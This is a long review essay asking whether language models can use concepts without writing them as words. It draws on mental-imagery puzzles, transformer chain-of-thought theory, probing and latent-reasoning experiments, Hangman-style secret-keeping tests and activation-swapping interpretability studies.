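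The task may never have depended on pictures as much as psychologists assumed. One of the 100 human participants reported no mental imagery at all and had the fifth-highest score. That is only one person, but across the whole group people with more vivid imagery did no better than others, and if anything did slightly worse. Of the seven people with the most vivid imagery, three scored above the middle of the group and four scored well below it. McCarty and Morales describe the models' ability as "visual" mental imagery that may not be pictorial. If mental imagery means picturing something, it seems more accurate to say that the models solved an imagery task without showing that they have imagery.

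### Written steps in place of pictures

GPT-5 did much better when it had more tokens for reasoning. Its score rose at every level, from 2.04 with minimal reasoning to 3.35 with high reasoning, although the last increase, from medium to high, could be due to chance. McCarty and Morales take this as a sign that language may be enough for the task.

That may be right. A model that has written "the flat side is now at the bottom" can reread the sentence when the J arrives, much as a person might look back at a sketch. But extra tokens also give a model more computation, whatever their content, and we can't tell from GPT-5's scores which of the two helped. A researcher could test this by altering a written step, such as changing "bottom" to "top", and checking whether the answer changes to match. GPT-5 also scored about a point above the minimum with very little reasoning, though some of that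 could come from items it already knew.

McCarty and Morales also asked some models to draw a picture at each step and consider it before answering. The pictures lowered o3's score from 3.13 to 2.77 and made no clear difference to GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.0 Flash. With pictures, o3 also stopped benefiting from the extra reasoning. These results are only weak evidence against the idea that a lack of pictures is the models' main handicap. Image generators often make mistakes when they combine shapes, and a bad drawing of a D would mislead a person as well, so good pictures might still help.

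The result is also limited as evidence about text-only models, because GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro all accept photographs and so could have learned about shapes from pictures. McCarty and Morales consider three possibilities. A text-only model that succeeded would have to rely on descriptions. A model also trained on images might have stored visual information in a language-like form. Or it might manipulate something like real pictures internally, which they think is less likely because models are bad at composing images from parts.

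A text-only model that did well would be the best evidence that words are enough, but Qwen 3, which learned only from text, had the lowest score of any model. Qwen 3 VL, a version that takes images, did not do significantly better, so training on images doesn't guarantee success. None of the openly available models reached the human average, and McCarty and Morales aren't sure why. They have shown that some models with visual training can solve these items from written instructions, but whether a model could learn to do so from text alone is still open.

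### When the puzzle is itself a picture

These results seem to conflict with those of Hayashi and Hirata, who found that GPT-5.2 often failed cube puzzles even with a tool that rotated the cubes for it. But when the tool could also reset the cube stacks to a standard view, so that matching stacks looked identical, the model got up to 97.5% right, which shows that it could compare two pictures well once the objects in them were lined up.

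GPT-5.2 had difficulty with movement. When Hayashi and Hirata showed it an object before and after a turn of 15 degrees, it identified only one of six turns correctly. When the object had turned down, the model answered that it had turned up and gave the visible top as its reason. Hayashi and Hirata also asked four image generators to draw an object after a small turn, and the generators returned the original picture.

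The two studies give the model different material to start from. The words "capital D" name a shape that people have described many times, and the umbrella instructions spell out each movement. In the cube puzzles, the model has to work out both the shape and the movement from the picture. A model that is good at reasoning from descriptions and bad at reading pictures would do well with the letters and badly with the cubes. It would also gain little from its own drawings, as o3 did. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the model the position of every cube as three numbers. If it still failed, the problem would be its reasoning about space and not only its vision.

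Hayashi and Hirata also tested VGGT, another transformer, which other researchers had trained to work out camera positions from pictures. VGGT found the correct rotation for 41 of 80 pairs of pictures, while the language model, turning the objects step by step with the tool, matched only 14. Since both models are transformers, Hayashi and Hirata think the difference probably comes from training rather than from the language model's design.

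### Drawing without a picture in mind

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar diagnosis by looking at mathematical proofs. In *Insofar As I Think LLMs "Don't Really Understand Things"*, he reports that models often defined a symbol to mean one thing and later used it in an incompatible way. He prefers to start a proof from an intuitive picture of why the claim is true, and then translate the picture into mathematics. He compares this to drawing a map from a picture in one's head. The pieces fit together because they all copy the same picture, so if they don't fit, there probably was no picture. He concludes that models seem to lack a unified mental model, and he guesses, without much confidence, that aphantasic people who drew separate parts of an animal would also produce parts that don't match.

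A model without mental images probably doesn't have to think in words. McCarty and Morales cite a study by Bainbridge and colleagues that tested people's memory with drawings. People without mental imagery were worse than others at remembering objects, but no worse at remembering where things were. They had apparently kept a consistent layout in memory without picturing it.

Several readers replied to Wentworth that people are inconsistent too. One said that students and professional mathematicians often make this kind of error in proofs. Another recalled a video game player who advised building something "as soon as possible" and then put it near the bottom of their own list of priorities. A reader also pointed out that people constantly restart conversations with models, which exposes the models' flaws. Someone who had the same debate a hundred times and lost their memory after each one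 would look shallow too.

The replies seem right that the errors are weak evidence that models lack mental images, since people who have mental images make the same errors. Wentworth also accepts that larger models put together larger consistent pieces, which suggests a difference of degree. Even if he is right that models have no unified picture, it doesn't follow that they think in the words they write, because a mind could hold many wordless pieces of knowledge that don't fit together.

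### Words as handles

In the 2008 essay *Words as Mental Paintbrush Handles*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, asks readers to imagine a triangular lightbulb. Few people have seen one, but most can picture it, with sharp edges or smooth ones. Yudkowsky compares concepts to paintbrushes that draw images in the mind, and words to the handles, which let one person take hold of another's brushes. The word "apple" is only five bytes long, far too short to specify what an apple looks like, so most of the information must already be in the listener.

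Yudkowsky sides with Kosslyn and calls the doubts about mental pictures "spectacularly silly". But his view of concepts counts against the articulation claim, because he thinks the concept of an apple is wordless. Besides forming a mental picture, people use the concept to recognise an apple, know what to do with one, and make some sense of the phrase "cheese apple". Someone who couldn't form the picture might still do the other things.

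One comment on the essay describes a California chess champion who said he could not visualise anything but could still play blindfold. He remembered facts, such as which square a piece attacked along a diagonal. This is only an anecdote, and the champion thought better imagery would have made him a stronger player. But if it is true, he kept track of a whole chessboard without the kind of picture Wentworth has in mind.

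### How much sensory content words carry

Aristotle claimed that people cannot think without images. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* contrasts this with evidence about people blind since birth. They talk much as sighted people do, and their knowledge of things that sighted people learn by seeing is often very similar to sighted people's.

Colour is a good test, because nobody can touch, smell or taste it. According to *Consensus Paper*, an article on abstract concepts, many blind people can tell that red is closer to orange than to green, know that colours form a circle, and can reason about what gives things their colours. They must have learned all this from other people's words.

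Blind people's knowledge of how things look has gaps. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. This may be because people often mention how big elephants are but seldom compare bears with cows. In another study, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to group them. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* found that blind and sighted people share a lot of knowledge but differ in the details, especially for animals.

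So words seem to carry a good deal of information about appearance, with gaps where speakers have had no reason to mention something. This is encouraging for text-only models, but the comparison is limited because blind people can feel the shape of a banana and walk around a room, which gives them a lot of spatial experience that a text-only model lacks.

The evidence on models shows a similar mixture of knowledge and gaps. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2025) cites earlier research showing that models arrange colour words in much the way that people perceive the colours. It also summarises a 2025 study in Nature Human Behaviour by Xu and colleagues, who compared how people and models rated words. Text-only models' ratings agreed less well with human ratings on sensory and motor features than on features that have little to do with the senses or movement.

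Wang and colleagues suspected that such tests miss some of what a model has learned, and tried to bring it out by telling a text-only model to "see" or "hear". They used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. Qwen3-32B, which has learned only from text, turned each caption into a vector, and a vision model that had learned only from images did the same for each picture. They then checked whether the two models considered the same items similar. For item i, let L(i) be the k captions closest to its caption, and V(i) the k pictures closest to its picture. With n items, the alignment between the models is

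alignment = (1/n) × Σ |L(i) ∩ V(i)| / k

This is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common. It is 1 if the models always have the same neighbours and 0 if they never share any.

The language model's alignment with the vision model was higher when it continued each caption for 128 tokens than when it only read the caption. Telling it to "see" raised this alignment further and lowered its alignment with a model trained on sounds. Telling it to "hear" had the opposite effect. For the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya", the name of a dish, the model without an instruction wrote about where the dish comes from, and the caption's neighbours included a lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. When told to "see", the model wrote about fried rice and omelette, and the neighbours were other dishes.

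The instruction to "see" or "hear" worked only if the model went on to write. If the model only read the caption, the instruction lowered the alignment. Alignment also fell when Wang and colleagues removed the sensory words from what the model wrote. It fell again when they added random visual words to the captions, so sensory vocabulary doesn't help unless it fits the scene.

These results support the view that words help a model use what it knows about appearances, but they are much weaker evidence that the knowledge consists in the words. Wang and colleagues measured alignment after the model had written by averaging its activations at the positions of the new tokens. Passages about rice and omelettes will have activations similar to those for other passages about food, so part of the effect may reflect what the text is about. The model also had to know that the dish contains an omelette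 before it could write that. The practical benefit was small. When a smaller Qwen3 model answered questions about pictures from their captions, telling it to imagine seeing the pictures raised its accuracy from 64.8% to 67.1%.

### From no pictures to only written words

Pylyshyn doubted that people think in pictures, but he did not conclude that they think by speaking. The descriptions he proposed instead were mental structures that a person could use in silence. *Conceivability and possibility* quotes the psychologist Allan Paivio, who defined such propositions as "completely amodal abstract conceptual structures". "Amodal" means that they belong to no particular sense, so they are no more like heard speech than like pictures.

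A model's activations are neither pictures nor output tokens. They could contain Pylyshyn's descriptions, a layout of a scene, or something psychology has no name for. The articulation argument leaves out these possibilities when it moves from a lack of pictures to the tokens a model writes.

Activations could be a medium separate from words even if all they do is select the next token. Much of what happens in a chess player's brain ends in a movement of the hand, but the player doesn't think with the hand. A defender of the argument would need to show that the activations contain nothing that could count as a concept until the token appears. In the debate about people, experimenters who had only answers and response times could not observe the intermediate steps. With an open model, researchers can record every activation and change it to see how the answer is affected.

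## What writing a word down does for a transformer

Writing a token does two things for a transformer. It carries the result of one forward pass into the first layer of the next, which allows longer chains of computation. It also selects one continuation from the several that were possible before the software sampled the token. Anyone who thinks a model can use a concept only by writing it has to show that using a concept always requires one of these two things.

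### What a token passes on

A forward pass goes through each of a model's layers once, whether the question is easy or hard. Attention lets each position use what earlier positions computed in lower layers. At layer 10, for example, a position can use what earlier positions had computed by layer 9, but not what they compute at layer 20. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, so no chain of computation inside its activations can be longer than 28 layers, however long the text is.

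Writing a token gets around this limit, because the token enters the next pass at the first layer. If the last layer has computed that the first part of a sum is 5, and the model writes "5", every layer of the next pass can use the 5. A model that writes ten tokens goes through its layers ten times, and each pass can build on the results of the one before.

At every step, a transformer can attend to the activations at all earlier positions, so it is wrong to say, as people sometimes do, that each pass wipes everything except the token it produced. The software normally stores the activations it needs for this to avoid computing them again. After "the animal that spins webs", a model may have a pattern for "spider" in its activations at "webs", and later positions can use that pattern even if the word never appears.

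Kocakir and Ugurdag's *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (November 2026) points out that a transformer's stored activations depend only on the tokens and the weights. Storing them saves work but adds no information, because the software could compute them again from the text. The text and weights determine everything except the random draw when the software samples a token.

A token carries much less information than the vector the model predicts it from. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits. In Qwen3-1.7B, the vector has 2,048 numbers, which take up about 33,000 bits at 16 bits each. The model probably doesn't use all of those bits to tell different things apart, so the real gap is smaller, but still large.

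### What written steps make possible

Suppose a conjurer puts a ball under one of five cups and then swaps the cups, two at a time. Anyone with a list of the swaps can follow the ball by going through them in order. A transformer takes in the whole list at once, but it has a fixed number of layers to combine the swaps, and the list can be any length. If the transformer can write, it can note the ball's position after each swap, and each note takes only a little computation.

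The formal explanation of why such notes help dates mostly from 2023. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal credit other researchers with showing that written steps let a transformer solve one kind of arithmetic problem that it probably can't solve without them. The paper's own theorems cover whole classes of problems.

Without written steps, a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that a circuit of simple logic gates, some of which take a majority vote, can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. Following the ball is probably not in this class. It is a task for a finite-state machine, a device with a fixed number of states that updates its state with each new input. Finding out whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets is probably outside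 TC⁰ too.

The power of a transformer that can write depends on how many steps it is allowed to take for an input of n tokens. The last row of this table comes from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), and the other rows come mostly from Merrill and Sabharwal.

| Written steps allowed | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
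| In proportion to log n | Little or nothing more |
| In proportion to n | Every problem that a finite-state machine can solve, and some others |
| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n³ | Exactly the problems in P, which a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n |
| No limit | Anything that a computer can solve |

Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that in the proofs for the lower rows, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. Each written token records one step of the machine. To find the symbol under the head, the transformer adds up the head's moves so far, finds the last time the head was in the same place, and reads off what it wrote there. The tokens serve only as a record, so the proofs would work just as well if none of them were words.

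The theorems describe idealised transformers. To show what written steps make possible, Merrill and Sabharwal assume that each attention head considers only the positions that match best, that a layer can normalise a selected part of a vector, and that the precision of the numbers grows slowly with the length of the text. Under these assumptions suitable weights exist, but a trained model may not have them. The limits without written steps concern whether a transformer can handle inputs of every length, so a 28-layer model may still follow the ball through a dozen swaps without writing anything.

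The limits also depend on unproved conjectures. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, nobody has ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem in P, although researchers believe that P is much larger. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved a result that doesn't need this assumption. Let CoT(r(n)) be the class of problems that transformers can solve with a number of written steps in proportion to r(n). For any reasonable r(n) of at least n, and any ε above zero, however small,

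CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε))

The symbol ⊊ means that the second class contains everything in the first and something more. For example, a transformer can solve some problems in n^1.01 steps that it can't solve in n steps, or in any fixed multiple of n. So a transformer that can write enough steps is certainly more powerful than one that can't write any, but we can't tell from this whether the ball and cups problem needs those steps.

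### Is it the words or the extra computation?

The imagery puzzles left open whether GPT-5 benefited from the words it wrote or only from the extra computation. A blank token adds computation but no content. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of blanks, relative to input length, can solve the problems in TC⁰ and no others. Blanks let it work on more parts of a problem in parallel, but they don't let it build one result on another. Written steps do, because each contains a result that the next pass can start from.

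A transformer can also build one result on another without writing the intermediate results down. Merrill and Sabharwal considered transformers that repeat a block of their layers before they answer. If the number of repetitions grows slowly with the length of the input, and the input includes enough blanks, the transformer can solve problems that are probably outside TC⁰, such as the one about the one-way streets. The theorems therefore suggest that a long problem needs many computations in sequence, and that writing is one way to get them.

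Experiments with blank tokens have had mixed results. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) cites one study in which a model performed worse when its written steps were replaced with dots, and another in which a model benefited from blank tokens because it had been trained with them. Both results fit the theorems, but they could also just mean that models need training on an unfamiliar kind of input.

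None of these results suggests that using a single concept requires a written word. The problems that need written steps are long ones, where the amount of work grows with the input. Recognising that a web-spinning animal is a spider takes a few steps at most, however long the conversation gets. The theorems are good support for the view that writing helps a model use what it has, especially on long problems, but that view is much weaker than the articulation claim.

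### What a model has worked out before it writes

A model that writes out its steps might be working out the answer as it goes or explaining an answer it already has. *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) tested this with small puzzles such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". Finding B takes one addition and finding A takes two. The main model they tested, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote out the steps and got nearly every puzzle right.

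They used probes, simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's activations. They trained a separate probe for each layer and text position on 10,000 puzzles, then tested it on 2,000 new ones. If a probe can correctly predict from the activations that B is 5 before the model has written anything, the model has probably already done that sum.

Before the model began to write, the best probe found B in 99.7% of the puzzles and A in 54.7%. After it began, the best probes found both every time. Putting the one-step equation first made little difference, so accuracy depended on how many steps a value needed rather than its position in the puzzle. For a value that took three steps, the best probe was right 25% of the time before the model wrote. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time, so the activations held some information about the harder values, but apparently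 not a finished answer in most cases.

Models from the Llama, Yi and Mistral families mostly showed the same pattern. The two-step value was easier to find in some larger models, such as Qwen2.5-14B, where the best probe got 72.5%. All these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and more capable ones may do more before they write. In Anthropic's experiment with the web-spinning animal, for instance, Claude got from webs to spiders to eight legs without writing down any steps.

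Some puzzles included an equation that had nothing to do with the answer, such as "C = 4 + 5". The probes still found the value of C 99% of the time before the model started writing, although the model never wrote it. This counts against the idea that the model could do the sum only by writing the result. But a probe can detect information that a model never uses, and it might do the sum itself if the activations contained the 4 and the 5 separately. The puzzles mixed addition and subtraction, which makes this harder for such a simple classifier but doesn't rule it out.

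Kudo and colleagues therefore also gave Qwen2.5-7B a puzzle with "B = 2 + 4" and replaced some of the model's activations with ones from the same puzzle with "B = 2 + 3". The final answer always changed to match the second puzzle when they replaced activations where the probes could read B, and never changed otherwise. This shows that the activations where the probes could read B affect the answer. It is weaker evidence that the model used the finished sum, because those activations came from around the digit that differed between the puzzles. The model may have picked up the 3 and then done the addition as it wrote.

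They then made the same change but forced the model to continue from the written steps for the original puzzle. This time its final answer always matched those steps. Kudo and colleagues conclude that the values a model works out in advance affect its answer by influencing what it writes. That is plausible for this task, but the test somewhat favored the written steps. By the end they included "A = 1 + 6", so the model could finish the sum without knowing anything else about B.

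The experiment suggests that both descriptions are partly right. These models did simple sums before writing and relied on the written steps for longer ones.

### Latent reasoning

If written steps help by carrying results from one pass to the next, software could carry the results in some other form. The model Coconut carries them as vectors, feeding the last layer's vector straight back in as the input to the next pass instead of turning it into a token. This makes it a fairly direct test of whether intermediate steps have to be words.

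Coconut beat written reasoning on the test mentioned earlier, but it has done worse on arithmetic. In *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2026) trained two small models with Coconut's method, with full written reasoning, and with VITAL, a new method that combines the two. They tested the models on four sets of arithmetic word problems.

| Method | GPT-2: accuracy | GPT-2: steps | Llama-3.2-1B: accuracy | Llama-3.2-1B: steps |
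|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full written reasoning | 45.2% | 25.9 | 52.8% | 24.3 |
| VITAL | 42.4% | 9.4 | 49.1% | 9.1 |
| Coconut | 38.4% | 8.0 | 36.8% | 8.0 |

The accuracies are averages over the four sets, and a step is either a written token or a vector that the software feeds back.

VITAL adds a small component, the gate, that decides at each step whether the model writes. If h is the last layer's vector at the current position, the input to the next step is

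- the vector for the token that the model writes, if the gate chooses writing
- h itself, if the gate chooses silence

Zhou and colleagues trained the gate on worked solutions, which for the models in the table were strings of equations rather than sentences. They used another program to score each token's importance, kept the top fifth in each step of a solution, and replaced each stretch of other tokens with a single silent step. They began with the start of each solution and gradually extended this to the rest, so that the model learned to write less. Finally, they had the model try many problems and rewarded it for correct answers, with a bonus for short solutions.

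The results for Coconut and VITAL show that a model can get many of these problems right while writing few or none of its steps. They don't show how much the silent steps contribute, because every method in the comparison uses some steps. The models may have been able to solve the easiest problems without any.

Coconut does worse at arithmetic even though a vector can hold much more than a token, possibly because small errors build up as the software keeps feeding the vectors back. Writing a token removes these errors, because a vector that only roughly stands for 240 becomes exactly "240". Similarly, untidy handwriting doesn't affect a long sum on paper if each figure is still readable. Zhou and colleagues tested this explanation by adding random noise to the vectors, and Coconut's accuracy fell more than VITAL's.

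The tokens written with VITAL support this explanation. In one comparison, Qwen3-1.7B learned from solutions in ordinary language. The tokens it wrote with VITAL included a much larger share of numbers than full written reasoning did, and fewer function words and punctuation marks. Similarly, two of the patients with severe language loss could calculate with digits although they had lost most of their number words. In both cases, the benefit seems to come from exact symbols, which need not be part of a sentence.

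Which tokens the model writes seems to matter less. With Qwen3-1.7B on the same four sets, writing the most important tokens gave an average accuracy of 65.4%, a random selection gave 64.1%, and the least important ones gave 62.1%, about the same as Coconut. Each result on a problem set generally came from one training run, so the 1.3-point gap between the first two could be due to chance. Full written reasoning was the most accurate, at 71.3%.

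On a different set of tests, Qwen3-1.7B scored 50.8% with VITAL, against 49.4% with full written reasoning, and used about a third as many steps. Its whole lead came from science questions. VITAL was slightly or clearly behind on the three maths tests, even though it had extra training with reinforcement learning and the model with written reasoning did not.

So the intermediate steps don't have to be words, but written symbols such as digits are good for keeping exact results.

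### Thinking of a number

Writing also settles choices, and the case that a model needs to write is stronger here. A person asked to think of a number from one to ten without saying it will usually have a particular number in mind a minute later. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same is true of a language model in *LLMs Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*.

Each trial began with a user asking the model to think of a number from 1 to 10 and keep it secret. The model's side of the conversation then contained a reply that it had thought of one. Next, the researchers asked whether it was a particular number, such as 7. They asked about each of the ten numbers 200 times, always from the same starting point, and recorded how often the model said yes.

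If a player picks the number i with probability p(i) and answers honestly, the probability of a yes to "Is it i?" is also p(i). The player always has exactly one number, so

p(1) + p(2) + … + p(10) = 1

This holds even if the player picks some numbers more often than others. If the ten rates of yes add up to much more or less than one, the player either has no particular number in mind or isn't answering honestly.

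In the first version of the paper, which Huang and colleagues later retitled *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, the sum was 0 for GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and several versions of GPT-4o because these models said no to every number. The sum was 0.03 for o4-mini, 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.195 for the largest Llama 3.1 model. When models said yes, it was most often to 7.

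The sum was close to one for two models, the smallest Llama 3.1 (0.98) and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o (1.085). But a player with no number in mind who said yes at random a tenth of the time would also get a sum of about one. GPT-4o's result was likely an accident of this kind, because its sum was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.005 when it was 1 to 40.

One weakness of the experiment is that the researchers wrote the model's reply that it had thought of a number, so the model never had a turn in which to choose one. If nobody has chosen a number, "no" is arguably the right answer to all ten questions, and a sum of 0 doesn't show that the model forgot anything.

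This objection is weaker for a model without hidden reasoning. As Kocakir and Ugurdag explain, activations depend only on the tokens and the weights, so they would have been the same if the model had written the sentence itself. The objection is stronger for reasoning models such as o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which might have picked a number in their hidden reasoning, given the chance.

### Keeping an object in mind

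Huang and colleagues also asked models to imagine an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. They counted how many questions a model answered before it contradicted itself, for instance by saying its object was larger than a car and smaller than a football. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in all 200 trials, most often after 20 to 30 questions. The larger GPT-4o answered all 250 questions without contradicting itself in 27 of its 200 trials.

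Huang and colleagues think the models had no object and were just generating answers to fit their earlier ones, which is easier for a model that handles long texts better. That fits GPT-4o's advantage. But a person who was thinking of a bathtub might also make a mistake somewhere in 250 comparisons, so a contradiction doesn't prove there was never an object.

A chatbot that answers consistently in a game of twenty questions may not have chosen an object either. It could keep its answers consistent with at least one object and choose one only when it has to give a name. In an earlier discussion that Kocakir and Ugurdag cite, Shanahan and colleagues used the game to argue that a chatbot is better described as many possible characters at once than as one fixed character.

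Kocakir and Ugurdag show with a simulation that such a player can be impossible to detect from the game. They used Bulls and Cows, in which a host thinks of a five-digit number with no repeated digits and tells the guesser how many digits are right and how many of those are in the right place. There are 27,216 possible numbers. One simulated host picked a number at the start. The other never picked one, but answered each guess as if its number were a random choice from those that still fit all its earlier answers. Games took 5.92 guesses on average with either host.

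A host playing this way that ignored its earlier answers had contradicted itself by the fifth turn in 79% of games. One that took them into account on 95% of its turns still did so in 12% of games. In November 2026, the same researchers played five games against ChatGPT Voice. In every game, it claimed to have chosen a number and then contradicted itself, first doing so between the fourth and seventh turns. Five games against one product is a small sample, but the model gave its own answers, unlike in Huang and colleagues' work.

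### The Hangman theorem

Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, give a proof that explains these failures. They consider a chatbot whose replies depend only on the visible conversation. Each reply y at turn t comes from a probability distribution

y(t) ~ π( · | H(t−1), x(t))

where H(t−1) is the conversation so far, x(t) is the user's new message, and π stands for the chatbot.

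Suppose the chatbot is hosting a game of Hangman, and the player has found "_ a _ e". The word could be "game" or "lake", and the player now guesses "g". The host has to fill in the first letter if the word is "game", or say that there is no "g" if it is "lake". But the visible conversation is the same in both cases, so the chatbot has the same probabilities for its reply and can't be sure to answer correctly in each.

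The proof by Baldelli and colleagues shows that such a chatbot can't keep to a choice that the visible text and the weights don't determine, such as a random one. It doesn't quite establish their broader conclusion, that no such chatbot can guarantee both to keep its word secret and to stay consistent with it. A chatbot that always used "lake" could do both. Its weights would determine the word at every turn without the chatbot writing it, and a player who didn't know its habits would have to work it out. The word could even depend on the player's opening message, because the model could work it out from the message again at every turn.

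To test this, Baldelli and colleagues had models play four turns of Hangman and then made several copies of the conversation. In one copy they asked for the secret word, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular word, using five candidates that all fitted the game so far. A model passed if it said yes to the word it had revealed and no to the others. Four open models with no private memory passed in only 2% to 12% of games. Programs that searched the earlier conversation for useful facts hardly helped, which makes sense, since the word had never been in the conversation.

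The same models passed 82% to 98% of games when they could keep their hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. A short private notepad worked about as well for most of them. In the best version, the software had the model rewrite its notes after every turn, then put them back into the model's input without showing them to the player. The largest model then passed every game, with notes typically under 100 tokens. Keeping all the hidden reasoning took about ten times as much space.

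In a second task, the model played a patient with a secret illness and answered questions about symptoms. One model, Qwen3-32B, passed only 18% of the time, even with the same kind of private notepad. It could have written down the right illness and still answered questions about it incorrectly.

Whether a chatbot can keep a secret therefore depends partly on the software around the model. Many systems have deleted a model's hidden reasoning after each turn. According to Kocakir and Ugurdag, newer Claude models keep it by default and OpenAI lets developers keep it, but it is not publicly known whether ChatGPT Voice does. They propose storing the secret number outside the model and having ordinary code score the guesses.

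The notepad is hidden from the player, but it is still text. So a model that makes a random choice seems to need to write the choice down somewhere to keep it. Latent reasoning, as in Coconut, would not help on its own, because the vectors that the software feeds back without sampling also depend only on the text and the weights. A person, by contrast, can remember an arbitrary number without saying or writing it.

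This is the best case for saying that a model has something only by writing it down, but it applies to the model's choice of a word, not to its concepts. A model that can't remember whether it picked "game" or "lake" may still know what a lake is. Its concept of a lake, if it has one, comes from its weights, which are the same at every turn, so it doesn't depend on what the model wrote in an earlier turn.

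## Concepts active in a model before it writes them

Even if a model's concept of a lake comes from its weights, the model can use the concept only when it is active during a forward pass. The articulation claim implies that the concept can't become active until the word appears. Researchers can test this by reading and changing the model's activations. The most detailed attempt is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied several Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

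### A list of unspoken words

The researchers used a method they call the Jacobian lens to look for activation patterns that make a model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly.

Let h(ℓ, t) be the vector at layer ℓ and position t. A small change to it also changes the last layer's vectors at position t and at every later position t′. The researchers measured these effects in 1,000 passages of 128 tokens and averaged them:

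J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over all passages and all positions t′ ≥ t

This gives one matrix for each layer. To read a vector h from layer ℓ, they compute

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h))

Multiplying h by J(ℓ) estimates what h will contribute to the last layer. The "norm" step rescales the result, and W then turns the rescaled result into a score for each token. W is the unembedding matrix, which the model uses to score tokens from its last vector. Sorting the scores gives a list of words.

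If "spider" is at the top of the list, then on average across many texts, vectors like this one tend to make the model write "spider" at some point. The model may not write it soon, or at all. The averaging matters because a vector can make a word more likely in one text for reasons specific to that text.

An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J(ℓ) and multiplies h by W directly. It works well in late layers but gives mostly noise in earlier ones. Another older method, the tuned lens, uses matrices trained to match the model's final prediction, so it tends to skip the intermediate steps. On a question that leads from Mars to the colour red, the tuned lens gave "red" from an early layer onward, while the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The Jacobian lens predicts the next token less accurately than both older methods, but its purpose is to find active concepts that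 the model is not about to write.

In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists make little sense. In the middle layers they contain sensible words, which often stay on the list from one position to the next. In the last few layers, the next token dominates the lists. When a user asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lists included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the request nor the reply.

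The method also gives each token its own pattern, a direction in the activations that raises that token's score. Only about 25 of these patterns are clearly active at a time, and together they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

### Soccer, spiders and France

The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was high on the list, and the model answered "Soccer". They then ran the test again and exchanged the pattern for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby". If the matrix V has the two patterns as its columns, and V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, then c = V⁺h measures how much of each pattern is in the vector h. The new vector is

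h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ swaps the two amounts in c. The rest of the vector stays the same. After the swap, the model answered "Rugby".

The pattern was defined by its tendency to produce "Rugby", so it isn't surprising that it did. For a more informative test, the researchers recorded the model's activations when someone asked it about a concept, and split them into a part made of 16 word patterns and a remainder containing everything else the model represented about the concept. The first part held only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it for another item's put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. An equally large change to the remainder did so in 5%.

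The question about the animal that spins webs is a better test, because "spider" is not in the answer. The researchers tried 50 questions that need an intermediate step that the model doesn't write out. When they swapped the intermediate concept for another, the answer that fit the new concept became the most likely one in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

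Swapping an intermediate concept, such as "spider", took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, such as "8", so the model seems to use "spider" before it has worked out the answer. If the pattern for "spider" simply contained some of the pattern for "8", the two swaps should have worked at the same layers.

Arithmetic gives similar evidence. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lists showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successive layers. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 made the model much more likely to answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made 133 more likely, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Since 63 led to different answers depending on which number it replaced, later layers must still have been calculating with it. But replacing the 4 or the 17 made almost no difference, which suggests that the model did the first addition without using word patterns.

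A planned word can also affect the words before it. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model continued with a line ending in "the coming fight". The pattern for "fight" was already active at the start of the new line. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "light", the ending became "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too.

To test whether one pattern serves several purposes, the researchers wrote prompts about France's capital, main language and continent. When they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" in the same way each time, the model answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic adds that the currency became the yuan. Some philosophers treat this kind of flexible use as a mark of having a concept.

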